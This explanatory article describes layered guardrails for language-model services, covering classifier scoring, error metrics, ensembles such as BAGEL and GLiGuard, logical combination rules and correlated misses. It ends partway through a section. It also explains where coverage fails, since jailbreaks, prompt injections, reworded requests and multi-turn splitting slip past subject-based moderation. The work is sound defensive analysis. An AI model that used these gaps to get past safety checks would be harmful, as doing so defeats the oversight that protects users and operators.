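# Layered guardrails built from category-specific classifiers: how they work and where their coverage fails

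## What is a layered guardrail, and what does each classifier look for?

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that can block what a user sends to the model or what the model sends back. Companies add guardrails to chatbots and other services based on large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce more text) because the models sometimes comply with harmful requests, even after being trained to refuse them. A layered guardrail combines several checks, many of which are classifiers, models that only sort text and are usually far smaller than the main model. A specialist classifier recognises one category of malicious content. The stack is the whole set of classifiers and other safeguards whose combined results determine whether an input passes.

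### The path of a request

When someone sends a question to a chat service, an input check examines the text before the main model receives it. If the check blocks the text, the service returns a stock refusal without running the main model, which saves computing time. Otherwise, the main model writes an answer or refuses by itself. An output check then examines the response, and the service either delivers it or replaces it with the stock refusal. Some guardrails also examine the main model's internal activity while it processes the prompt, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in computer security).

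A classifier at any of these points gives text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score is above a threshold that the operator sets. The decision boundary separates the texts the classifier flags from those it doesn't. To shape this boundary, developers train the model on examples labeled "malicious" and "benign" until its scores separate the two groups. Lowering the threshold afterwards catches more malicious text but also flags more benign text.

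A classifier's score is not necessarily a probability, even if it looks like one. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used toxicity classifier whose developers normalised its scores against a data set that was half toxic. The proportion in real comment sections is very different, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that seven in ten such comments were toxic. Researchers who used the classifier chose their own threshold for each study and often did not report it.

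The simplest way to turn several scores into one verdict is to take the highest. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used the highest score across all harmful categories to compare moderation services that return one score per category. With a common threshold, this is a veto rule, under which a flag from any classifier blocks the input. A text about self-harm therefore counts as caught even if only the violence score is high.

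### Counting the errors

A classifier can err by passing a malicious input or by flagging a benign one. Take an invented test with 1,000 inputs, 100 of them malicious:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of malicious inputs that get through, 20 of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. F1, the figure most studies report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Accuracy is of little use here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 90%.

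F1 depends on how common malicious inputs are in the test, and in real traffic they are rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. Among 100,000 such prompts, a self-harm classifier with the error rates from the table would catch 32 of the 40 that involve self-harm and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Precision would drop to 0.6% and F1 to about 0.01, even though the classifier is the same. A good F1 on a benchmark where half the prompts are malicious is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users the classifier would obstruct.

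None of these figures measures how often attackers obtain a harmful answer. In the example, 20 malicious prompts reach the main model. If the model refuses 14 of them and an output check stops two of the remaining answers, four attempts succeed, so the breach rate is 4% while the input miss rate is 20%. Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for both. Wang and colleagues reserve it for attempts that pass the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer, and they call the miss rate the "pass guardrail rate". *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines "attack success rate" as the share of malicious prompts that its detector classifies as benign, which is a miss rate. The two papers' attack success rates are not directly comparable, because the first measures the whole service and the second measures only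 the detector.

A low breach rate may not be due to the guardrail. The main model may have refused the request or failed at the task. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, found that attacks sometimes fail because the model cannot carry out a request in its disguised form.

Two breach rates can be incomparable if they allow different numbers of tries, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98%. They found a published study that compared a best-of-392 rate of 0.89 with a rival method's single-try rate of 0.31.

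The judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer was harmful. If it flags a share t of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, a true breach rate b is measured, on average, as t·b + f·(1 − b). In Chouldechova and colleagues' worked example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This is because the judge's errors are more often false alarms for the first system and more often missed harmful answers for the second.

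The test prompts can be mislabeled as well. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that one study had labeled as forbidden political activity and found only one whose fulfilment would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Such errors also distort miss rates, because a classifier that correctly passes a harmless prompt is counted as having missed a harmful one.

### Two meanings of "category"

"One classifier per category" can mean two different things. A category may be the subject of the harm, such as violence, weapons or self-harm. Or it may be the form of the attack, the way in which the text tries to get its result. Hassan and colleagues distinguish three forms:

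- A direct harmful request states openly what the person wants.
- A jailbreak disguises or frames the request so as to manipulate the model into setting its safety rules aside.
- A prompt injection hides a malicious instruction inside a task or text that otherwise looks ordinary.

A request's subject and form vary independently, so a request about weapons can come in any of the three forms. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one task for the subject, with 14 harm categories, and another for the form, with 11 jailbreak strategies. The model scores each label separately and counts a score of 0.5 or more as a detection.

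The difference matters because a classifier trained to recognize subjects may be almost unable to recognize forms. An injection that aims to extract a service's confidential instructions contains no violence or hatred for such a classifier to detect. Hassan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts text by subject, on nine data sets, most of which contain jailbreaks or injections. It let through 88% of the malicious prompts, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. Their comparison of the service with their own detector favors the detector, which they trained on other portions of the same data sets. The result mostly shows how the service performs outside its intended use, and builders misuse it in the same way when they expect "content moderation" to cover every form of attack.

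### From comment moderation to guard models

Subject categories came from online comment moderation. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Hartmann and colleagues examined. It scored short texts on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, threat, insult, identity attack and profanity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers later used it to grade the output of language models, but they couldn't control which version they were using. When one group rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labeled "toxic" fell by 49%. The service will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites a drop in demand for a standalone tool as one reason.

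OpenAI's 2022 moderation model (Markov et al.) widened the list to eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment and three severe subcategories. Each category had its own small output network on top of a shared language model, which reduced interference between categories compared with a single shared output layer. When the team compared the model with Perspective, each tended to do better on data labeled according to its own definitions, so any ranking of classifiers with different taxonomies may partly reflect whose definitions the test data follows.

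Meta's Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Inan and colleagues objected that existing tools did not distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, enforced one fixed policy, offered no way to retrain them, and were limited by the small models they used. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to take a conversation and a written list of categories and return "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. An operator could change the list without retraining the model.

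These systems are no longer current, but their design persists. Developers have not agreed on one list of categories. Llama Guard began with six, and Llama Guard 3 had 14, taken from a hazard list by the industry body MLCommons, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard used 13, as *Defensive M2S* (2026) notes, and Google's ShieldGemma (2024) had four. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) added a middle verdict, "controversial", for content on which policies differ. The benchmark *TRACE* (August 2026) compares 18 guard models, including Alibaba's reasoning-based YuFeng-XGuard family. Most current safety classifiers are still adapted general-purpose language models, according to *Opir* (2026), though compact designs such as GLiGuard have begun to compete with them.

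### Several specialists or one judge

Data is a large part of the reason to maintain several classifiers when one language model can take a whole policy as input. Rare categories need a deliberate search for examples. Markov and colleagues used their model's own scores to choose which prompts people should label, and for the rarest category this found 22 times as much undesired content as random sampling did. Inan and colleagues had no such pipeline, and their data set held 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. A team with separate classifiers can fix that kind of gap in one classifier without changing the others.

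Thresholds can also differ by category, so a service for novelists might tolerate a high violence score and still act on a low self-harm score. The system is also easy to update. In BAGEL, the ensemble that Hassan and colleagues built, covering a new kind of attack means adding one classifier of 86 million parameters and recalibrating, without retraining the existing members. Operators can also see from a specialist's flag which rule the text seems to break, which helps with appeals and audits.

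Some of these advantages do not require separate models. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and produces all its category scores in one pass. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7 out of 100, against 89.4 for the best of six much larger guard models. Those figures measure only how well the models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Another language model generated the category labels in GLiGuard's training data, and Zaratiana and colleagues call this supervision weak. Because a single model scores every category, retraining it for one category can also shift its scores on the others.

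A general judge, one larger model that assesses an input against a whole policy, is useful when there are no labelled examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, which label content under whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for harms that are new or changing, for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and for developers with too few samples to train a classifier for each risk. The judge also writes out its reasoning, which gives a fuller explanation than a category label but takes longer to produce.

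According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat the judge, which can also be slow and costly to run. Using a larger judge does not seem to close the gap by itself. The 120-billion and 20-billion-parameter versions both reached an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, and the smaller one was slightly ahead on a second benchmark, ToxicChat. The case for specialist classifiers is therefore strongest where a team knows the harm and can collect many examples of it. If nobody has labelled examples of a harm, there is nothing to train a specialist on, but a judge can at least be given a written policy that describes it.

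## How are specialist classifiers trained and combined?

BAGEL (Bootstrap AGgregated Ensemble Layer), which Hassan and colleagues published in February 2026, is an ensemble small enough to follow from the training of each specialist to the rule that combines several scores into one verdict. Its name refers to bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, an older technique that trains many models on random samples of one data set and averages their predictions to even out individual models' errors. BAGEL instead trains each model on a different data set.

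### Nine data sets, nine classifiers

Hassan and colleagues gathered nine public data sets containing 839,140 malicious and benign prompts. They used 70% of each set for training, 10% for calibration (choosing the threshold) and 20% for testing. They started with Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter classifier that Meta had already trained on jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each data set, they fine-tuned a fresh copy, which means they continued its training using only that set's training portion. Because each copy could already detect suspicious prompts in general, it needed far fewer new examples than an untrained model would. Each copy went through its training data three times.

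The resulting classifiers label each prompt only as malicious or benign. A flag from BAGEL therefore doesn't show which policy a prompt breaks, and operators who need to know would have to run a second classifier on the flagged prompts.

The nine data sets range from 1,042 to 464,000 prompts. The smallest has about 730 prompts for training and 104 for calibration. Two data sets hold 85% of all the prompts, so a score over the pooled test portions mostly reflects those two. The smallest contributes about 200 of the 167,828 test prompts, so BAGEL could get them all wrong with hardly any effect on the pooled score.

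Three of the data sets contain only jailbreaks, two contain only direct harmful requests, one contains only prompt injections, and the other three mix two or all three of these forms. None corresponds to a subject such as weapons or self-harm. Each BAGEL specialist is therefore specialised in a data set rather than a category, and it learns whatever distinguishes malicious from benign prompts in that set, including its compilers' habits of formatting and labelling.

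### Choosing five members and averaging their scores

Running all nine classifiers on every prompt takes a lot of computation, so BAGEL uses only five. A router chooses one of the five by predicting which specialist suits the prompt. The router is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of simple tests to the input and then vote. Hassan and colleagues trained it on the pooled calibration portions to predict which data set a prompt most resembles.

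The forest classifies a prompt from nine surface measurements, without using its meaning. Four are the proportions of white space, special characters, digits and capitals. The others are the prompt's length, its average word length, the number of common English words, the number of programming keywords and the entropy of the characters (how hard each one is to predict). The forest identified the right data set about 81% of the time with all nine measurements and 79% with only five. For comparison, always choosing the largest data set would be right about 55% of the time if the test kept the data sets' proportions.

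The forest learned to distinguish data sets, so its accuracy doesn't imply that properties such as the share of capitals indicate malicious intent, though Hassan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. Capitals would help the forest tell the data sets apart even if they were common in one for reasons unrelated to malice.

BAGEL draws the other four members at random from the remaining eight, so if the router picks the wrong specialist, the right one still has a one-in-two chance of being included. The right specialist therefore takes part for about 90% of prompts (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5), compared with 56% if BAGEL drew all five at random. A drawback is that the same prompt can go to a different group of specialists each time, so operators can't always reproduce a verdict when a user complains about it.

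BAGEL then averages the five scores and flags the prompt if the mean is above a threshold. To find the threshold, Hassan and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 on the pooled calibration prompts, searched around the best one in steps of 0.01, and kept the value with the highest F1. The search takes about 20 evaluations and works as long as F1 rises to a single peak and then falls.

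The best threshold fell as the team added specialists, from 0.69 with three to 0.58 with nine. This is probably because each new specialist has little relevant training for most malicious prompts and lowers those prompts' average score. The team therefore has to repeat the threshold search and retrain the router whenever it adds a specialist.

### What BAGEL scored

With five of its nine members, BAGEL had a miss rate of 0.095, a false alarm rate of 0.066 and an F1 of 0.922. Hassan and colleagues tested five other systems on the same prompts, including ToxicDetector, a classifier that takes its input from the internal representations of a seven-billion-parameter language model, and LastLayer, a software library that checks the structure of a prompt.

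| System | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five of nine members | 0.095 | 0.066 | 0.922 |
| ToxicDetector | 0.045 | 0.326 | 0.847 |
| Perspective API | 0.569 | 0.068 | 0.642 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.624 | 0.038 | 0.534 |
| LastLayer | 0.598 | 0.171 | 0.519 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.881 | 0.024 | 0.208 |

Each row shows a system's results at one threshold. ToxicDetector missed less than half as many malicious prompts as BAGEL but flagged almost a third of the benign ones. A higher threshold might have brought its results closer to BAGEL's. One figure for Perspective must be wrong, because a system that misses 56.9% of malicious prompts can't have an F1 above 0.60, even if every flag is correct.

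Going from five members to nine cut the miss rate from 0.096 to 0.080 and the false alarm rate from 0.067 to 0.051. Hassan and colleagues call this improvement marginal, since running only five saves about 45% of the computing. The improvement might still matter to a busy service, because nine members would raise 1,600 fewer false alarms per 100,000 benign prompts than five.

They also tested an ideal router, which always identified the best-matched specialist. Used alone, that specialist raised few false alarms but missed many malicious prompts, and adding other specialists at random helped. This supports averaging, but the result may not hold for specialists in general. In most of the smaller ensembles they tried, the specialist chosen by the random forest did nearly as well alone as the ideal arrangement. The imbalance between false alarms and missed prompts appeared when they added the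 ninth data set, which holds more than half of all the prompts.

### Giving each specialist its own threshold

Part of the trouble may have been the shared threshold. Classifiers that learn separately can place their decision boundaries at different points on the scale, so that 0.5 is a strong warning from one and an ordinary score from another. In a later version of the paper, Hassan and colleagues calibrate each specialist on its own data set. They find the threshold τ that gives it the best F1 and shift its score p so that this threshold lands at 0.5:

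p′ = p − τ + 0.5

Suppose one specialist has a threshold of 0.30 and scores a prompt at 0.45, while another has a threshold of 0.60 and scores it at 0.50. The mean of the raw scores is 0.475, which is below 0.5. Shifting each score so that its specialist's threshold falls at 0.5 gives 0.65 and 0.40, and their mean of 0.525 is above 0.5. The shift accounts for 0.45 being a high score for the first specialist.

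The correction is incomplete because it shifts each specialist's scores without rescaling them. After the shift, a specialist with a threshold of 0.9 can reach at most 0.6, while one with a threshold of 0.1 can reach 1.4 and so raise the average much more. Full calibration would also make equal scores mean equal probabilities, but that would require more labelled examples than the smallest data sets contain.

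### Testing on unfamiliar data

A more basic weakness of BAGEL's first results is that the training and test prompts came from the same data. Prompts from one data set often share templates, sources and formatting, and a classifier can score well by learning those features.

Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 data sets of attacks and ordinary prompts. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a language model as it processed each prompt. When the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, as is usual, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so this is almost perfect. When Fomin tested on each data set in turn after training only on the others, the AUC was 0.912.

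The loss in accuracy varied widely around the average, ranging from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points among the six data sets that came with official test portions. The largest loss was on a set of injection prompts that BAGEL also uses. Half of the prompts in that set are malicious, so the classifiers could not have done well on it in the ordinary test merely by recognising the data set and giving every prompt the same answer.

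Fomin also found that a classifier could identify which data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. His classifiers are a different kind from BAGEL's, so his figures don't apply directly to it. But BAGEL's router also recognises data sets, using only lengths and character counts.

Hassan and colleagues' revised paper evaluates BAGEL on five data sets not used in training or calibration. With five randomly chosen ensemble members, the system missed 34.2% of malicious prompts and flagged 30.7% of benign ones, with an F1 of 0.757. Few services could accept those error rates from a classifier that blocks prompts without further review. They had also replaced the largest of the original nine data sets and given each specialist its own threshold, so the difference from the original results doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar data.

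The F1 of 0.757 makes this result look better than it is. The three reported figures are consistent only if about 79% of the test prompts were malicious, and a detector that flagged every prompt in such a test would have an F1 of about 0.88. The revised BAGEL still beat the commercial moderation services and most of the other detectors on F1, but comparing systems on F1 alone favors those that flag prompts readily.

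The revised version also has a better router, DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters that processes the text itself instead of its surface features. With this router and three members, F1 rose slightly to 0.772, with a miss rate of 0.325 and a false alarm rate of 0.288. Choosing specialists more carefully saved some computing and removed a few errors, but most of the errors on unfamiliar data remained.

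The original evaluation also used only single prompts, although people can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. The revised BAGEL had an F1 of 0.660 on such conversations, without being trained on any. All the test prompts came from fixed collections, so neither version was tested against an adaptive adversary, who would change inputs in response to BAGEL's verdicts.

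Hassan and colleagues point out that the specialists also depend on the model they all start from, Prompt Guard 2, which had already been trained on jailbreaks and injections. Fine-tuning another copy might not be enough to catch a fundamentally different kind of attack. A new specialist also needs a large, representative data set, so there is always a delay between a new attack and a classifier for it.

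### When one specialist disagrees with the rest

Suppose one of BAGEL's five chosen members scores a prompt 0.95 and the other four score it 0.20 each. The mean is (0.95 + 4 × 0.20) / 5 = 0.35, which is below BAGEL's original threshold of 0.58, so the prompt passes. Under a veto rule with the same threshold, the score of 0.95 would block it.

A single member cannot raise such an average above the threshold by itself. Even if one specialist gives a prompt a score of 1, the other four must average more than 0.475. Averaging therefore works only if several members give a malicious prompt a fairly high score, including members trained on other data sets. In BAGEL this seems to happen often, perhaps because the data sets overlap and all the specialists started from the same model. If each specialist covered a separate category, the others would give the prompt low scores, and the average would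 stay below the threshold even when the relevant specialist scored it high.

Averaging may be better because the same five scores could belong to a harmless prompt that one specialist has misjudged. A veto rule would block that prompt, along with every other prompt that any specialist wrongly flags. The better rule depends on how often a lone high score is right. A correct detection normally produces only one high score when the specialists cover different categories, but a lone high score is more likely to be a mistake when they overlap a great deal.

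Pure routing avoids the conflict by running only one specialist. In the example, the prompt is blocked if the router picks the specialist that gave 0.95 and passes if it picks any of the others. This arrangement takes the least compute, but the result depends on the router's choice, and a router like BAGEL's always picks one of the data sets it was trained on, even for a prompt that resembles none of them. BAGEL compromises between routing and averaging by combining one routed member with four random ones.

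An operator can also mix the rules, for example by giving a veto only to specialists with few false alarms or only in the most dangerous categories. The same choices apply if the group includes a general judge.

### A veto inside one model

Tests of GLiGuard, the compact model by Zaratiana and colleagues, measure the benefits and drawbacks of vetoes. The operator writes the tasks and their labels, such as the names of the harm categories, in front of the text to be checked. The model processes labels and text together, so its internal representation of each label depends on the text, and a small shared component turns each representation into a score. Besides scoring harm categories and jailbreak strategies, the model gives an overall verdict of safe or unsafe. On short inputs, all of this takes 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for an eight-billion-parameter guard model that writes its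 verdict word by word.

In its full form, GLiGuard's rule for prompts is a veto. If the overall output is "unsafe", or any harm category or jailbreak strategy is present, the prompt counts as unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues switched these vetoes on and off and measured average F1 (out of 100) on five sets of prompts:

| Outputs that can flag a prompt | Average F1 | Change on SimpleSafetyTests | Change on OpenAI's moderation data |
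|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 87.0 | – | – |
| Overall verdict and harm categories | 87.7 | +4.3 | −4.0 |
| Overall verdict and jailbreak strategies | 87.2 | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| All three | 87.3 | +5.3 | −6.1 |

The vetoes helped most on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, where an extra flag is rarely wrong. They hurt performance on OpenAI's data, which has more borderline cases. On the models' answers, a veto for harm categories raised the score by 2.1 points on one benchmark and lowered it slightly on three others, leaving the average unchanged.

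These differences are small, and Zaratiana and colleagues chose the combination with the best average on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so its 0.7-point advantage may be partly luck. Still, three outputs did worse on average than two, which shows that the false alarms from an additional veto can lower the average more than its extra detections raise it.

The training data may explain why the category outputs added so little. People had labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 assigned categories only to the unsafe prompts, and every safe prompt automatically received the label "benign". The category outputs therefore learned almost the same boundary between safe and unsafe as the overall output. A specialist trained on data from another source would have had more chance of catching what the overall output missed.

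Zaratiana and colleagues examined some of the false alarms by hand. Many involved harmless uses of words such as "charge" or "punish", or prompts that opened like a jailbreak but contained an ordinary request. In other cases the benchmark's label was doubtful, so the vetoes probably cause somewhat fewer false alarms than the table shows, though nobody has measured how many fewer.

### Logical rules across categories

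Safety categories are often related. A text that gives instructions for self-harm is also about self-harm, and any text that encourages self-harm is unsafe. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses relationships like these to combine the scores, whereas a veto treats the categories as unrelated and averaging treats them as interchangeable.

Their system starts with a score for each category and one for "unsafe" overall. People then write rules, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe", and each rule has a weight that expresses its importance. The system considers every possible combination of true and false for the categories and for "unsafe". It gives each combination μ a value:

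F(μ) = (product of the scores' support for μ) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that μ obeys)

The final probability that the input is unsafe is the total value of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all combinations.

In a hypothetical case, the self-harm score is 0.8, the overall unsafe score is 0.4, and the only rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", has a weight of 2. This weight multiplies the value of any combination that obeys the rule by e², about 7.4.

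| Self-harm | Unsafe | Support from the scores | Obeys the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |

The two combinations in which "unsafe" is true account for 2.95 of the total 4.32, so the probability of "unsafe" is 0.68. The overall score alone was 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would have let the text pass. The probability rose because the self-harm score was high and the rule made the combination "self-harm but safe" much less likely. With a self-harm score of only 0.1, it would have risen only to 0.42. Rules can only spread existing evidence from one category to another, so a text that every specialist scores low will still pass.

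The number of combinations doubles with every added category, and 20 variables give more than a million. Kang and Li reduced the work by grouping related categories and reasoning within each group in turn, which took 6% of the time and was just as accurate.

Their main experiment keeps the specialists fixed and changes only how the scores are combined. They took category scores from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and a classifier called ToxicChat-T5, and combined them either by taking the highest score or by applying the rules. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over six test sets, the area was 0.869 for the rules, 0.816 for the highest score and 0.776 for the best single classifier.

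Taking the highest score from several classifiers sometimes did worse than using one of them alone. On TwinSafety, a test set that Kang and Li built from pairs of similar safe and unsafe sentences, Llama Guard alone reached 0.737. Taking the highest score across all three systems reached only 0.653, apparently because the other two gave high scores to the wrong sentences. The rules raised this to 0.758. A weak member can therefore make a veto worse, and a better combination rule can recover some of the loss.

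Kang and Li also report that the rules raised the detection of disguised harmful requests from 75% to 99%, averaged over six sets. This is weaker evidence because every prompt in that test was harmful, so it could not measure false alarms. The rules tend to raise scores, and raising every score will increase detection at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Against two methods that reword the whole request, detection was only 58% and about 37%, although Kang and Li suspect that some of the reworded requests had become less harmful.

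The main practical burden is that someone has to write the rules. The weights are easier to obtain. Kang and Li learned them from made-up category scores, labelling an example "unsafe" if any score was above 0.5, and the results were about as good as with real labelled data. To add a category, an operator adds a specialist classifier and a few rules that connect it to the others.

### Fifty-five probes that mostly agree

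All of these rules assume that the classifiers in a stack have learned different things. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used an unusually fine set of 55 categories, including employment scams, data theft, racial hatred and weapons. For each category, they trained a linear probe on a language model with eight billion parameters. A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Such probes add almost no computation if the model is already processing the prompt.

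Shah and colleagues trained each probe on ten harmful prompts from its category and ten safe ones. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind. They then combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores, and tested the combination on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy was 0.65, when guessing would give 0.50. This is an average over probes at different depths of the model, and those in the middle layers did better. On a second language model, the probes missed many more of the harmful prompts. Mathematics problems are also unusually easy to distinguish from harmful requests, so false alarms are probably more common in ordinary traffic than in this test.

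The result may have been poor because the 55 probes barely differed from one another. A probe's weights define an arrow, in a space with thousands of dimensions, that points in the direction the probe classifies as harmful. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 arrows. When Shah and colleagues clustered the probes by their weights, the clusters matched the categories no better than chance. They also listed the ten words that most strongly triggered certain probes. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, shared nine words, including "the", "spokesman" and "Halifax".

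Shah and colleagues conclude that the model represents harmfulness largely as one direction. But the probes could instead be nearly parallel because of how they were trained. Each learned to separate its category from safe prompts drawn from the same general collection, and none had to separate one harmful category from another, such as weapons from data theft. All of them could therefore have relied on whatever distinguishes harmful questions in general from that collection, including their style. Under either explanation, taking the highest score among the 55 probes should work much like using one probe with a low threshold.

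Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the model's activity and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still had a mean accuracy of about 0.87, so the model contained more information than the original probes had used, but the new probes also pointed mostly in one direction.

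## How much coverage does another classifier add, and at what cost?

Under a veto rule, where either classifier can block an input, a second classifier adds coverage only on the malicious inputs that the first one misses. Shah and colleagues' 55 probes added little to one another because they had learned nearly the same thing. Two mediocre classifiers can still protect a service well if their mistakes fall on different inputs. Their individual miss rates are not enough to determine how much those mistakes overlap.

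### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two classifiers on the same malicious inputs. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses, the share that both miss is p₁ × p₂. For example, two classifiers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%.

To allow for dependence, let M₁ be 1 when the first classifier misses an input and 0 when it doesn't, and define M₂ in the same way for the second. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives

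joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10%, the square root is 0.09 and the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.11 (the lowest possible here) | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate here. At 0.5, the second classifier still catches 45 of every 100 inputs that the first one misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same formula to language model safeguards and notes that a positive correlation reduces the gain from stacking without removing it.

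The formula requires both classifiers to receive the same input, so it fails if one safeguard alters the prompt before the next one checks it. Also, ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one classifier misses 5% and the other 70%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 5%, which caps ρ at about 0.15. At that cap, the weaker classifier catches nothing the stronger one misses, even though the correlation looks low. Comparing joint miss rates is therefore safer.

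### Why misses fall on the same inputs

Two classifiers can have correlated misses even if they share no code or training data, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each classifier misses 1% of one half of the malicious inputs and 19% of the other half, and that their misses are independent within each half. Each has an overall miss rate of 10%, but the joint miss rate is

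½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² = 0.0181

or 1.81% instead of 1%. The effect grows if the difficulty is concentrated in fewer inputs. If both classifiers miss 2% of nine-tenths of the inputs and 82% of the remaining tenth, each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 6.8%.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) made this argument about intrusion detectors, which monitor a computer network for signs of a break-in. They gave each possible attack its own probability of escaping each detector. Even if two detectors miss any particular attack independently, the rate at which both miss, over all attacks, is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss probabilities.

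Their argument came from research on safety-critical software, where engineers run several versions of a program in case one fails. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. In experiments, real versions failed together much more often than that, although several versions were still much more reliable on average than one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that claims of independent failure are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

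Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about the Colombian legal system. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All 15 failed on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have failed together on only about 0.003% of the questions if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

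The main model's own refusals are another layer in the stack, and they overlap with what a guardrail flags. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on several collections of attack prompts, six of which contained the same prompts for every guardrail. Without a guardrail, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to an average of 10.0% of the prompts across those six. The original Llama Guard, used as an input check, flagged 30% of the prompts. If its flags had been unrelated to the model's refusals, the rate of harmful answers would have fallen to about 7.0%, or 7.5% after allowing for differences between the six collections. The measured rate was 9.1%. Apparently, the model would have refused most of the flagged prompts or failed to give a harmful answer even without Llama Guard. This estimate is rough because the collections differ greatly in size and another language model classified the answers as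 harmful or not.

### Which classifier to add

If shared mistakes limit a stack, a builder might measure how much the candidate classifiers differ and choose the most diverse set. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten statistics that could be used for this. They include the correlation ρ, the disagreement measure (the share of inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers is right) and the double-fault measure (the share on which both are wrong, which on malicious inputs is the joint miss rate).

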